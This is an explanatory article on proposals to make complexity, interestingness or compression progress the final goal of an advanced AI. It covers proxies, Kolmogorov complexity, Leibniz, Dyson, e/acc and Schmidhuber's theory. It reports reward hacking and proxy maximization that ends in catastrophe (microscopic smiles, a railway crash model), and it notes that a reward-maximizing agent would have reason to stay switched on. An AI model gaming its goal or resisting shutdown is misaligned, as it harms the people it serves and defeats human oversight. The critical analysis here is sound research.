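# Complexity, interestingness and compression progress as goals for advanced AI

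## What it would mean to give an AI complexity or interest as its goal

Some researchers and technologists have proposed complexity, interestingness or compression progress as goals for an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They hope that an AI that pursued one of these with enough skill would fill the universe with something worth having, perhaps science or art or new kinds of life, even if humans did not control it. Critics answer that worthless patterns, such as random noise or puzzles that exist only so that a machine can solve them, would meet such a goal just as well or better. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek to compress its observations ever further. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts objecting from the audience that this goal would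 lead to something quite different from science and art.

### Final goals and maximizers

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Learning Spanish is a final goal for a student who does it out of love for the language, but not for one who does it to get a job in Madrid. Almost any capable AI would learn a good deal about the world while doing something else, but the proposals concern an AI that wants the learning, or the complexity, for its own sake.

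In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent AI could therefore have a final goal that looks pointless to us, such as only counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or only calculating digits of pi. If Bostrom is right, nobody can rely on an AI's intelligence to repair a badly chosen goal. His claim is about what is possible in principle and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such an agent, though he does think that simple goals like these would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values.

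A maximizer is an agent that picks, among all the options it can find, the one that scores highest on its goal. If its goal were complexity, it would make the most complex arrangement of matter within its reach. That arrangement might look nothing like rainforests, cities or symphonies, which people would probably think of first because they are typical complex things. We can therefore infer little about what such an AI would build from the fact that many good things are complex, because what it builds depends on which arrangement scores highest.

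### Proxies and unforeseen maxima

A proxy is a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what we care about and that we use in its place. Step counts, for example, are a proxy for fitness. Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, in southern China, wanted its students to be fit and told them to reach 10,000 steps a day on a phone app. Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes a device that some people bought to meet such targets. It costs 20 to 60 yuan ($3 to $9) and swings a phone back and forth, logging 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. A student could meet the daily requirement in about an hour and a half while asleep, and the device would log around 150,000 steps if left on day and night. In the United States, Wieczner (2016), *Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat*, reported that owners of fitness trackers strapped them to ceiling fans,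 hamster wheels and dogs. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day.

Among people who simply walk, more steps do mean more exercise, so the university's measure was reasonable. It fails at the top of the scale, where the highest scores come from a machine that gives nobody any exercise. Yudkowsky calls an option like this an unforeseen maximum, meaning the option that scores highest on a stated goal and that the person who set the goal did not think of. Let U be the score and V be what that person really cares about. They consider the options that come to mind, find that option A has the highest U, and are pleased that V(A) is high as well. But the agent can reach an option B, with U(B) greater than U(A) and V(B) far below V(A).

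Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. Its designer imagines it making people happy, but it covers everything in reach with microscopic smiling faces. The article *Edge instantiation* explains their size using an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An agent that maximizes one feature of a situation tends to push every feature the goal leaves free to some extreme. Here the goal rewards the number of faces and leaves their size open, so the AI makes them tiny to fit in more. On this account, the result is to be expected and has little to do with an unlucky choice of wording.

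*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how wrong a proxy has to be for this to happen. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, so there are four possible settings.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
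| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's values match ours in three of the four settings. Suppose it chooses each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × value to the AI), a rule that Cross and colleagues use to represent an agent with optimizing power k. If the proxy stays the same and only k increases, humans do worse. At k = 0 the AI chooses at random, and humans get 0.50 on average. At k = 10 it picks the crash 70% of the time, and the human average falls to 0.26. At k = 50 it picks the crash more than 99% of the time, and humans get less than 0.01.

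Cross and colleagues chose those numbers as an illustration. They prove that, in their finite model, if humans rate no state as perfect, a test that lets through even one wrong value can let through a proxy whose maximum is the worst outcome. The proof does not establish how often this would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the fair caution that, although a proxy correlated with its target need not share the target's maximum, it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful under optimization pressure.

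Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a loophole its designer did not intend, have been benign. They also prove that, under conditions they spell out, a capable enough agent with a fixed and imperfect goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe, whereas random behavior in the same setting is safe. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount even gives good results. The danger therefore depends largely on how hard the AI optimizes. Cross and colleagues accordingly favor designs that limit optimization, such as an agent that picks an action from the best few percent instead of the very best one. *Edge instantiation* casts doubt on the simplest versions of this idea. An AI told only to fill a cauldron, with no credit for extra water, may still flood the room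 to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Complexity may not be a proxy at all. Someone might hold that complexity itself makes a world good, in which case there is no separate value V for it to diverge from. That person still has to look at the highest-scoring world and be willing to call it good, and finding that world requires a definition of complexity.

### Three strings of a million bits

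The best-developed definition starts from description length, the number of bits needed to write down some data by a given method. A million zeros take a million bits if written out in full, but very few if written as "a million zeros". To remove this dependence on the method, the definition uses the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. The length of that program in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, usually written K. Vitányi (2020), in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, describes it as the length of the "ultimately compressed version of a file".

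Three strings, each a million bits long, show how it behaves.

| String | A short description | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | 130 bits |
| The first million binary digits of pi | A program that computes pi, and where to stop | 1,500 bits |
| A million coin flips | "Print", followed by the whole string | 1,000,000 bits |

A 16-character line of Python code is enough to produce the zeros, which comes to 128 bits at eight bits a character. Gibbons's *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi* gives a program of about 170 characters, or some 1,400 bits, that produces decimal digits of pi until the computer runs out of memory. Changing it to produce binary digits and stop after a million should add little. Both figures are the lengths of known programs, so the true minimum may be lower.

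Nobody can try every program to find the shortest description of the coin flips, so *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses a counting argument instead. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. With k = 20, the chance that a million coin flips have such a description is below one in a million, so for practical purposes their shortest description is the full list of flips.

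Using another programming language would change K by at most a constant, however long the string is, because a program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length.

A more serious limit is that no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and was 100,000 bits long. With a few more lines of code, it could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K is at least a million. The extended program would still be not much more than 100,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. The same argument rules out longer programs if the million is raised enough. Any ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit on K, but in general there is no way to tell whether a shorter description exists.

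K can't be computed, so a designer who wanted an AI to maximize it would have to use a computable measure instead, which would again be a proxy. A standard file compressor, for instance, would leave the digits of pi at roughly a million bits, so by that measure they would be about as complex as the coin flips, though their K is hundreds of times smaller. Researchers have devised other measures, such as logical depth, which is the computing time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it.

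### Complexity, interest and learning

Discussions of this subject often run together goals that would have an AI do different things. Take a jungle that nobody has ever visited.

If the goal is the complexity of the world, all of a jungle's complexity counts, whether or not anyone knows about it.

If the goal is interestingness to an observer, the score depends on the observer. A botanist and someone bored by plants would score the same plant differently, and the botanist's own score would change after ten years of fieldwork. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a relation between an object and the current state of whoever learns from it. Anyone who proposes that an AI should make the world interesting should therefore say whether they mean interesting to us, to the AI, or to some ideal observer.

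If the goal is the AI's learning progress, the rate at which its predictions or skills improve, then the jungle has value only while the AI is still learning from it, because the goal measures a change inside the AI. One way to measure this change is compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves on its stored history when it gets better at finding regularities there. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) sets out a formal theory in which interest depends on this kind of progress, so a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring.

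### By design or by training

Someone could build one of these goals into an AI, as *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes. It defines the patterns worth seeking as those the agent can currently learn to compress or predict better, and it predicts that an agent with this kind of curiosity would come to study mathematics and physics on its own.

An AI could also acquire such a goal through training. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they may pick up something like human curiosity without anyone intending it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains two tests for this. One gives a model ambiguous requests and counts how often it asks for clarification. The other gives it multiple-choice dilemmas in which exploring something unknown would reduce safety, and counts how often it explores anyway. The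 dilemmas seem to be better evidence of curiosity for its own sake, since a model may ask for clarification simply as a means of answering well. Even a strong result on the dilemmas would show only that curiosity is a drive competing with others, not that it is a final goal the model maximizes.

If a designer writes the goal as a formula, critics can look for what would maximize it before anyone builds the machine. A drive that comes out of training has no formula to examine, but it might capture far more of what people mean by "interesting" than any formula could.

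People disagree about whether a future shaped by an AI with one of these goals, by either route, would be worth anything. Some think it would, because they consider a more complex universe simply a better one. Schmidhuber bases his case on compression progress, which in his theory already drives artists and scientists. Others argue more modestly that a curious AI would at least keep humanity around, since people are more interesting than bare rock. Critics of all these views hold that human interest and boredom are too particular for any simple rule to capture. Others agree, but expect an AI trained on human culture to share our sense of what is interesting without such a rule. Some think the world the AI makes would matter only if someone were there to experience it.

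## The view that a more complex universe is a better one

The idea that a richer world is a better one dates back at least to 1686, when the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* that God had chosen the most perfect world, the one that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The hypotheses are roughly the laws of nature, and the phenomena are everything that follows from them. Leibniz compared this world to a curve that is easy to construct but has remarkable and far-reaching properties.

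### Simple rules, rich results

Leibniz argued that every world obeys some rule, so obeying a rule cannot by itself make a world praiseworthy. If someone jots down points at random on a sheet of paper, he wrote, there is always a line, drawn according to a fixed rule, that passes through all of them in the order they were made.

This means little, as an example with a hundred points shows. If each point takes 10 bits for its horizontal position and 10 for its vertical position, the whole list takes 2,000 bits. Two polynomials, one for each direction, can pass through all the points in the right order, but together they need 200 coefficients, one for each coordinate, so in general the rule is no shorter than the list. Leibniz concluded that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever conforms to it passes for irregular.

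In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin reads Leibniz's remarks as an early version of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which Chaitin helped to found. For Chaitin, a scientific theory is a program that computes the observations, and it explains them only if it is much shorter than they are. Observations with no such program are random. Leibniz lacked only an exact measure of how complex a rule is, and program length supplies one. Chaitin admires the remarks as prescient, though he mentions that some philosophers find them confused and ambiguous.

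Leibniz's standard is still quite different from maximizing Kolmogorov complexity. If simple laws and a simple starting state determine everything that happens, the whole world has a short description, however rich it looks. A maximizer of Kolmogorov complexity would therefore rank it below a world of coin flips, which Leibniz would not. Among the million-bit strings, the digits of pi come closest to his ideal, but a world consisting only of those digits would hardly be the best one. He also didn't say how to measure which world is "richest". His standard was for choosing the laws of a world, and an AI can't change the laws of physics. It could apply the standard only to what it builds, perhaps by looking for short plans that produce rich results.

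### Diversity and growth as a direction to follow

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the idea a modern form in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). His "principle of maximum diversity", quoted in Scientific American's *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies*, is that the laws of nature and the universe's starting state make it "as interesting as possible". On this view, life is possible but not too easy, and whenever things get dull, something turns up to challenge us. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2016), Dyson goes further, proposing that ours is the most interesting of all possible universes and that our fate as human beings is to make it so. The principle therefore gives people a task as well as describing the universe. Dyson held it tentatively. In a speech from 2000, reproduced by the quotation site WIST (2023), he disclaimed any ability to read God's mind and introduced the principle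 with "perhaps".

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord, both pseudonyms, published its founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022, setting out what they called a physics-first view. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who co-founded Extropic, a startup that develops AI chips.

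The notes start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord treat life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of this. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They therefore think people should follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, and should feel no special loyalty to biological life. Their direct goal is growth in intelligence and energy use, and complexity comes along with it.

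Verdon has kept to this approach. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). More than twenty minutes of the debate were on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization, according to the chapter list of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

These writers differ a good deal, but three arguments recur among them and their allies: that a forest is better than bare rock, that human-centered values are parochial, and that the universe is heading toward complexity anyway.

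### A forest or bare rock

Most people would rather the universe contained a forest than the same mass of bare rock, even if neither they nor anyone they know would ever go there, and they are sorry when a species they have never seen dies out. Dyson appealed to this feeling in the same speech, citing the glory of forests and flowers as evidence that God loves diversity. The first goal in *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014), a paper on goals for a very powerful AI, is to preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. Such an AI would carry genetic material to barren worlds and encourage as much variety there as possible. The value of richness would explain why this seems good, and why a new kind of forest seems to add more than a second copy of an existing one.

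But a forest differs from a rock in many ways besides richness. It is alive, some of its animals can feel, and intelligent creatures might one day evolve there. To find out whether richness matters by itself, we need to compare things that differ in richness and little else. If an explosion shatters a smooth slab of rock, describing the fragments takes far more bits than describing the slab did, but few people would say the explosion improved the planet. Leibniz could fairly reply that he meant a different kind of richness.

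Diseases are a harder case for Dyson. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and hardly anyone wants it back, even though the world now has one fewer life form in the wild. Yet in Scientific American's *Freeman Dyson's Solution to the Problem of Evil*, Dyson lists plagues, along with comet impacts, ice ages and death, among the things that keep us from settling into a rut. People do seek out difficulty, and a life without any would probably be dull. That is a reason to want some challenges, but an AI that maximized diversity would have no reason to spare us the worst ones. The preference for forests also leaves open whether a forest has value without anyone there to experience it. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore disagreed about whether a beautiful world would be worth anything if nobody could ever see it.

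If richness means description length, extra copies add almost nothing to it. A program that prints one forest can print a million identical forests with about 20 more bits, enough to write the number one million. This may be acceptable for forests, but it is harder to accept for identical people.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a society of software minds, where the question would be practical. Copying a mind would be as easy as copying a file, though developing, storing and running it would still take resources. Hutter expects life to become much more diverse, since anyone could modify minds and experiment with them. He also expects each life to lose value, as information did when printed books replaced manuscripts and electronic files replaced books. Someone with a backup from yesterday might play a deadly game, since they would risk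 losing only one day. Hutter thinks it may even become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill minds that are abundant or have backups. He expects the inhabitants to compete for computing power, which would remain scarce.

This is mostly a prediction about what people in such a society would care about, and a low price does not settle what something is worth. A cheap paperback is as good to read as the manuscript it came from. A copied mind also stops being an exact copy once it has its own experiences, so within a year a million copies might be a million rather different people. Hutter leaves open whether there are universal values. He suggests two candidates, diversity and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. A universe could be extremely diverse without any such species surviving in it.

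### Are human-centered values parochial?

Beff Jezos and bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to see human enhancement as the only moral path forward, and they expect people to look back on that view much as we look back on geocentrism. Özkural warns that always preferring humans to machines may amount to speciesism, and adds that we may well become machines ourselves. This concern is serious because human tastes come from the evolution of one primate on one planet. An AI that served only those tastes might fill whole galaxies with luxury homes and sports cars, which are Özkural's examples of what people might spend their resources on. Much of what we now consider moral progress also consisted of caring about more beings.

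The comparison with geocentrism does not work, because geocentrism was a false claim about the position of the Earth, which astronomers refuted by observation. A woman who cares more about her own children than about strangers' children is not claiming that hers are at the center of anything, so observation could not prove her wrong. The charge does count against the idea that only humans matter, but people can give up that idea and care about aliens and conscious machines too, without adopting complexity as a goal.

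Besides, the love of richness is itself a human taste. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) lists "interesting" alongside "delicious", "beautiful" and "sexy". He argues that these words all originate in human evolution, so there is no guarantee that a superintelligent AI could define them rigorously. An AI that finds its goal undefined is dangerous, because nobody knows what it would do next. For example, an AI told to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven might discover that there are no souls. Tegmark therefore considers six quantities that a physicist could probably define in terms of the arrangement of particles. The table lists them, each with a world that might score well on it.

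| Quantity to maximize | A world that might score well |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Heat death, in which everything is uniform and nothing changes |
| Share of matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* | Every available atom in a bacterium |
| Causal entropy, a proxy for future opportunities | An AI that gathers resources and keeps its options open forever |
| The AI's ability to predict the future | An AI that eats up the solar system to predict a little better |
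| Computing capacity of the universe | All matter in computers, whatever they compute |
| Amount of consciousness, measured as integrated information | 10 billion people in unbearable suffering, ahead of 9 billion happy ones |

Tegmark raises the problems with entropy and consciousness, and Özkural raises the problem with prediction. The other three problems come from taking each quantity literally. The list does not include complexity or diversity, though several of its entries are closely related to them.

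Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable. He also argues that a precise goal would probably be bad for humans, because we are a historical accident and do not seem to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. If so, any such goal could be better met by rearranging our atoms. This does not prove that no good definable goal exists, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks complexity is one, because an AI that maximized complexity would keep humans only if no other arrangement of the same matter were more complex.

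Özkural reaches a similar place from the opposite direction. He thinks it very improbable that a badly programmed AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants goals that do not depend on human culture at all. But he finds something wrong with each of his own candidates:

- An AI that protects life and culture might decimate humans if they threatened the biosphere.
- One that maximizes the number of free minds could fill the universe with identical small ones.
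- One that maximizes knowledge might torture people to measure how much pain they can tolerate.

Özkural decides that no single rule seems sufficient and proposes combinations, with limits on resources and a rule against interfering with other agents.

The accelerationists can reply, more modestly, that they never meant to discard every human value, only the attachment to human bodies. This fits their notes, in which they wrote of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critic's close reading, rejects as plainly false the accusation that Beff Jezos does not care about consciousness. A central disagreement in it is instead with the notes' assurance that nobody need worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent systems that are not conscious, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. Beff Jezos and bayeslord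 offer no evidence for this beyond their view that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. If they are wrong, competition could just as well spread zombies through the universe.

### Where the universe is heading

Athenarium's *From superstrings to vibrant wings* quotes Dyson's description of cosmic history as a series of broken symmetries. The universe began featureless and grew more varied as it cooled. Later, a uniform ocean gave rise to cells, predators and prey, and a uniform population of apes developed different languages, arts and religions. Each break made new kinds of diversity possible. If this has gone on for nearly 14 billion years, an AI that adds to the complexity of the universe would seem to be continuing something much larger than itself.

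The universe does seem, broadly, to have grown more complex, but this is weaker evidence for a law than it looks. Nobody could observe a universe that had stayed featureless, so any observers will find growing complexity in their past. The trend also may not last. As Tegmark notes, a closed system without gravity ends in boring uniformity. Milk poured into coffee, for example, makes intricate swirls for a few seconds and then mixes evenly.

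The physics that accelerationists cite is too narrow to support their conclusion. They rely on a theorem, due to the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, that compares a sequence of microscopic events with the same sequence run backwards. If the sequence releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as probable as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is 10kT, it is about 22,000 times as probable. This explains why logs turn to ash and ash never turns back into logs. But the theorem alone doesn't determine which of two different futures is more likely, such as one where a forest burns this summer and one where it goes on growing. For that we would also need to know how fast each process can happen and what could prevent it. Faster dissipation can also easily reduce complexity, as when a fire releases in hours the energy that a forest took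 decades to store.

In the notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that physics favors matter that turns free energy into entropy, but that people should aim for a civilization that turns free energy into "utility". Producing utility is a much better goal, but the theorem is not about utility.

Competition does not reliably produce variety either. The notes cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population, and conclude that we should keep variety high. But selection also reduces variety. In a population split evenly between a type that leaves one offspring and a type that leaves three, average fitness is 2 and the variance in fitness is 1. A generation later, the fitter type makes up 75% of the population, the average is 2.5, and the variance is 0.75. After another generation, these figures are 90%, 2.8 and 0.36. Variety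 survives only if something keeps adding new types, which is presumably why the notes call for freedom to experiment. Hutter expects competition among software minds to leave mainly one kind, minds whose goal is to acquire resources.

Even if the universe does tend toward complexity, it doesn't follow that complexity is good. A reader of the notes made this point with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the "will of the universe" is for her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that has no bearing on whether to treat her.

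Dyson had some sympathy for mixing knowledge with values. Dyson (1979), *Time without end*, a paper on the far future of life, calls the ban on doing so one of the "most firmly entrenched taboos of twentieth-century science". Scientists are free to talk about values, but they still need a reason for thinking that diversity is good, and the age of the trend is not such a reason. Dyson did think that diversity was good in itself, and called it "a great gift" that life has brought to our planet, as Gifford Lectures' *Freeman Dyson* records. On that view the trend is welcome, but it is not what makes diversity good. Someone who loved diversity would have even more reason to act if the universe were getting simpler.

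The accelerationists' best reply avoids that step. They argue that smarter and faster-growing civilizations will outcompete the rest, and that trying to hold civilization in its present state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", so whatever we care about, we should be among those who grow. This matters, but it justifies growth only as a means, and only as much growth as survival requires. The winners might also no longer care about what we wanted to protect. Hutter guesses that a world of such competitors would be neither heaven nor hell.

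They add that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had been afraid of evolving into something new. That is true, and we are glad they evolved because we are the result. But in deciding whether to let AI succeed us, we are in our ancestors' position, and they did not have that reason to be glad.

Not everyone who reasons from physics favors acceleration. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also treats AI safety as a problem of physics, but it puts stability and symbiosis ahead of unbounded short-term optimization. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shares the accelerationists' hope that technology will bring a far brighter future, but argues that direction matters as well as speed. He sees dangers behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and thinks people have to choose among them deliberately.

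## The proposal that an AI should maximize compression progress

Schmidhuber proposes that an agent should receive a reward whenever it finds a way to store its past experience in fewer bits. Leibniz and Dyson both admired rich worlds, but neither explained how to measure richness or interest. Schmidhuber's proposal provides a measure, though it applies to what an observer learns and not to the world itself.

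### A reward for saving bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber describes an agent that works in four steps:

1. It stores everything it senses and does, and every reward it receives.
2. It spends part of its computing time improving its compressor.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.
4. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward in the future.

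Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain would have room to store everything from its lifetime. A life rarely lasts much longer than 3 billion seconds, and the brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If half of them stored 6 bits each, there would be space for about 100,000 bits per second of life, roughly what a film of reasonable quality needs. Schmidhuber (2010) acknowledges in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the systems built by then looked at only part of their history, to save time.

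In the fourth step, the agent decides what to look at next, much as a baby picks up one toy and not another. This distinguishes it from an ordinary file compressor, which takes whatever data it is given. An earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), gives the rule that when no outside reward or punishment is at stake, the agent should choose data that yield progress in compression.

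In its simplest form, the reward is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here t counts time steps, and h(≤t+1) is the history, everything the agent has stored up to and including step t+1. p(t) is the agent's compressor at step t, and p(t+1) is its compressor one step later. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store h using p, including the bits needed to write down p itself. "Int" stands for intrinsic, because the reward comes from inside the agent, unlike food or points in a game.

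Suppose an agent has filmed falling balls and recorded, to the nearest centimeter, how far they had fallen at 1,000 known times within the first second. The distances range from 0 to 490, so each takes 9 bits to store (2^9 is 512). The agent then discovers that the distance in centimeters is 490 times the square of the time in seconds. Now it needs to store only the difference between each measurement and the distance this law predicts. If half of the measurements match the prediction and the rest are one centimeter too high or too low, the agent can record each match with one bit and each miss, including its direction, with two.

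| Time (seconds) | Recorded (cm) | By the law (cm) | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 78 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 176 | 176 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 313 | 314 | 9 | 2 |
| All 1,000 measurements | | | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| The law and the code for misses | | | 0 | 300 |
| Total | | | 9,000 | 1,800 |

The agent's reward is 9,000 − 1,800 = 7,200 bits. With only 40 measurements, the reward would have been zero, since the old method would take 360 bits and the new one 60 + 300 = 360. The reward for a law therefore depends on how much of the stored data the law covers. Schmidhuber uses the word "discovery" only for unusually large savings, such as the one from Newton's law of gravity. Einstein's theory of gravity allowed a further saving by explaining some observations that did not fit Newton's law.

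Both terms in the formula use the same history, so the reward doesn't fall just because the history gets longer. Suppose another 1,000 measurements come in and the agent learns nothing new. Its total rises from 1,800 to 3,300 bits, but the old and the new compressor both need 3,300 bits for the longer history, so the reward is zero.

C must also include the compressor's own length. Otherwise the agent could copy its whole history into the compressor, "predict" every measurement perfectly, and receive a reward of 9,000 bits without learning anything. Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the time. Under this version, a compressor that is 10 bits shorter but 1,024 times slower is no improvement.

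Over a fixed history, the rewards add up. An agent that shortens its description of the history from 9,000 bits to 5,000 and later to 1,800 earns 4,000 and then 3,200, the same 7,200 it would earn by going straight to 1,800. It can never earn more than the difference in length between its first description and the shortest possible one. To keep earning, it has to find new data that it cannot yet compress but could learn to.

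The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of these rewards over the rest of its life. Schmidhuber notes that this means considering the possibility of living longer. An agent capable enough to see that a longer life could bring more reward would have a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber defines beauty with the same quantities. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode something at a given time, the more beautiful it is to that observer. (He writes that beauty is "proportional" to the number of bits, but all his examples require the reverse.) For instance, someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face and record only how each new one differs from it. A face close to the typical one takes few bits, and on this theory looks beautiful. Schmidhuber adds that this would explain why many people prefer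 faces like their own, which they see every day in the mirror.

If B(D, O(t)) is the beauty of some data D to an observer in state O(t), then interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows:

I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to encode a song at the first hearing, then 600, 400, 350 and 350 at the next four. The interest of each repeat is the number of bits it saves over the previous hearing, which is 400, 200, 50 and then 0. By the fifth hearing, the song is as beautiful as it will ever be to this listener, but it no longer interests them.

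Taken literally, the definition of beauty implies that a blank canvas is more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer already regards as comparable, such as two drawings of the same face. That seems reasonable, but judgments of beauty then depend largely on the observer's sense of what is comparable, and he does not explain where that sense comes from.

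### The dark room and the noisy screen

Schmidhuber's agent, which seeks compression progress, would not spend long in a dark room or in front of a screen of white noise, because it could not keep getting better at compressing either one. An agent that sought only to predict its experience well could sit in the dark room forever, and one that sought only surprise could keep watching the noise.

Suppose a screen has 1,000 pixels, each either black or white. In a dark room, all of them stay black. The agent may earn some reward when it first notices this, but afterwards each new frame takes almost no storage, so there is nothing left to save. On the noisy screen, a coin flip sets each pixel in every frame. A record of 1,000 frames is then a million coin flips, which almost certainly have no shorter description, so the agent cannot make progress there either.

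Schmidhuber's first system, from 1990, instead rewarded the agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. That assumption is false for the noisy screen, as a comparison over 1,000 frames shows. The agent masters the pattern in the last row within 20 frames.

| What the agent watches | Reward for prediction errors (wrong pixels) | Reward for compression progress |
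|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| White noise | About 500 per frame, or 500,000 in all | Nothing |
| A new pattern | About 10,000 at most | Positive for up to 20 frames, then nothing |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would never stop watching random noise such as coin flips, because half its guesses would be wrong however long it practiced. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the "noisy TV" problem. A weak learner has a similar problem with patterns that are too hard for it, because its errors there also stay high.

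In 1991 Schmidhuber tried to fix this problem by adding a second component that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise kept sending the predictor wildly varying signals, but in the long run these hardly changed it, and the second component learned to expect little change. The system could then reward the agent for expected change in the predictor instead of prediction error.

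An agent can learn where to expect progress in places it has never visited. Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world of red and blue boxes, in which every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent needs only the rule "open the next unopened red box".

Whether data is noise depends on the learner, though. Schmidhuber points out that a simple statistical learner, which guesses the next digit from the last few, will do no better than chance on the digits of pi. It would find them as boring as coin flips. An agent that can search for programs might discover a formula for pi and collect a large reward.

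### Science, art, music and jokes

Science is the easiest case for the theory, because a scientist who runs an experiment and finds a law does more or less what the agent does with the falling balls. Schmidhuber thinks artists do the same thing less explicitly. They combine familiar things in a new way, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts do separately. If an observer needs 300 bits to describe one thing and 200 to describe another, and a picture brings out something they share, the two together may take only 420. The observer enjoys saving the 80 bits, perhaps without being able to say what became simpler, whereas a scientist has to write the regularity down.

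Schmidhuber advises against choosing the song you have just heard ten times in a row, which is like the dark room, and against one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely unfamiliar, which is like the noisy screen. He recommends music that is new enough to contain something to learn but familiar enough that you can learn it quickly. He uses the same reasoning to explain why Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop songs, and why people who have studied it tend to like it more.

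According to Schmidhuber, jokes have the same structure as works of art. In "A man walked into a bar. Ouch," for example, the last word reveals that the short word "bar" fits two different scenes. When he was learning to juggle three balls, he saw himself grin in the mirror whenever he managed a little longer than before, and he compares laughter to that grin. His small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up by herself.

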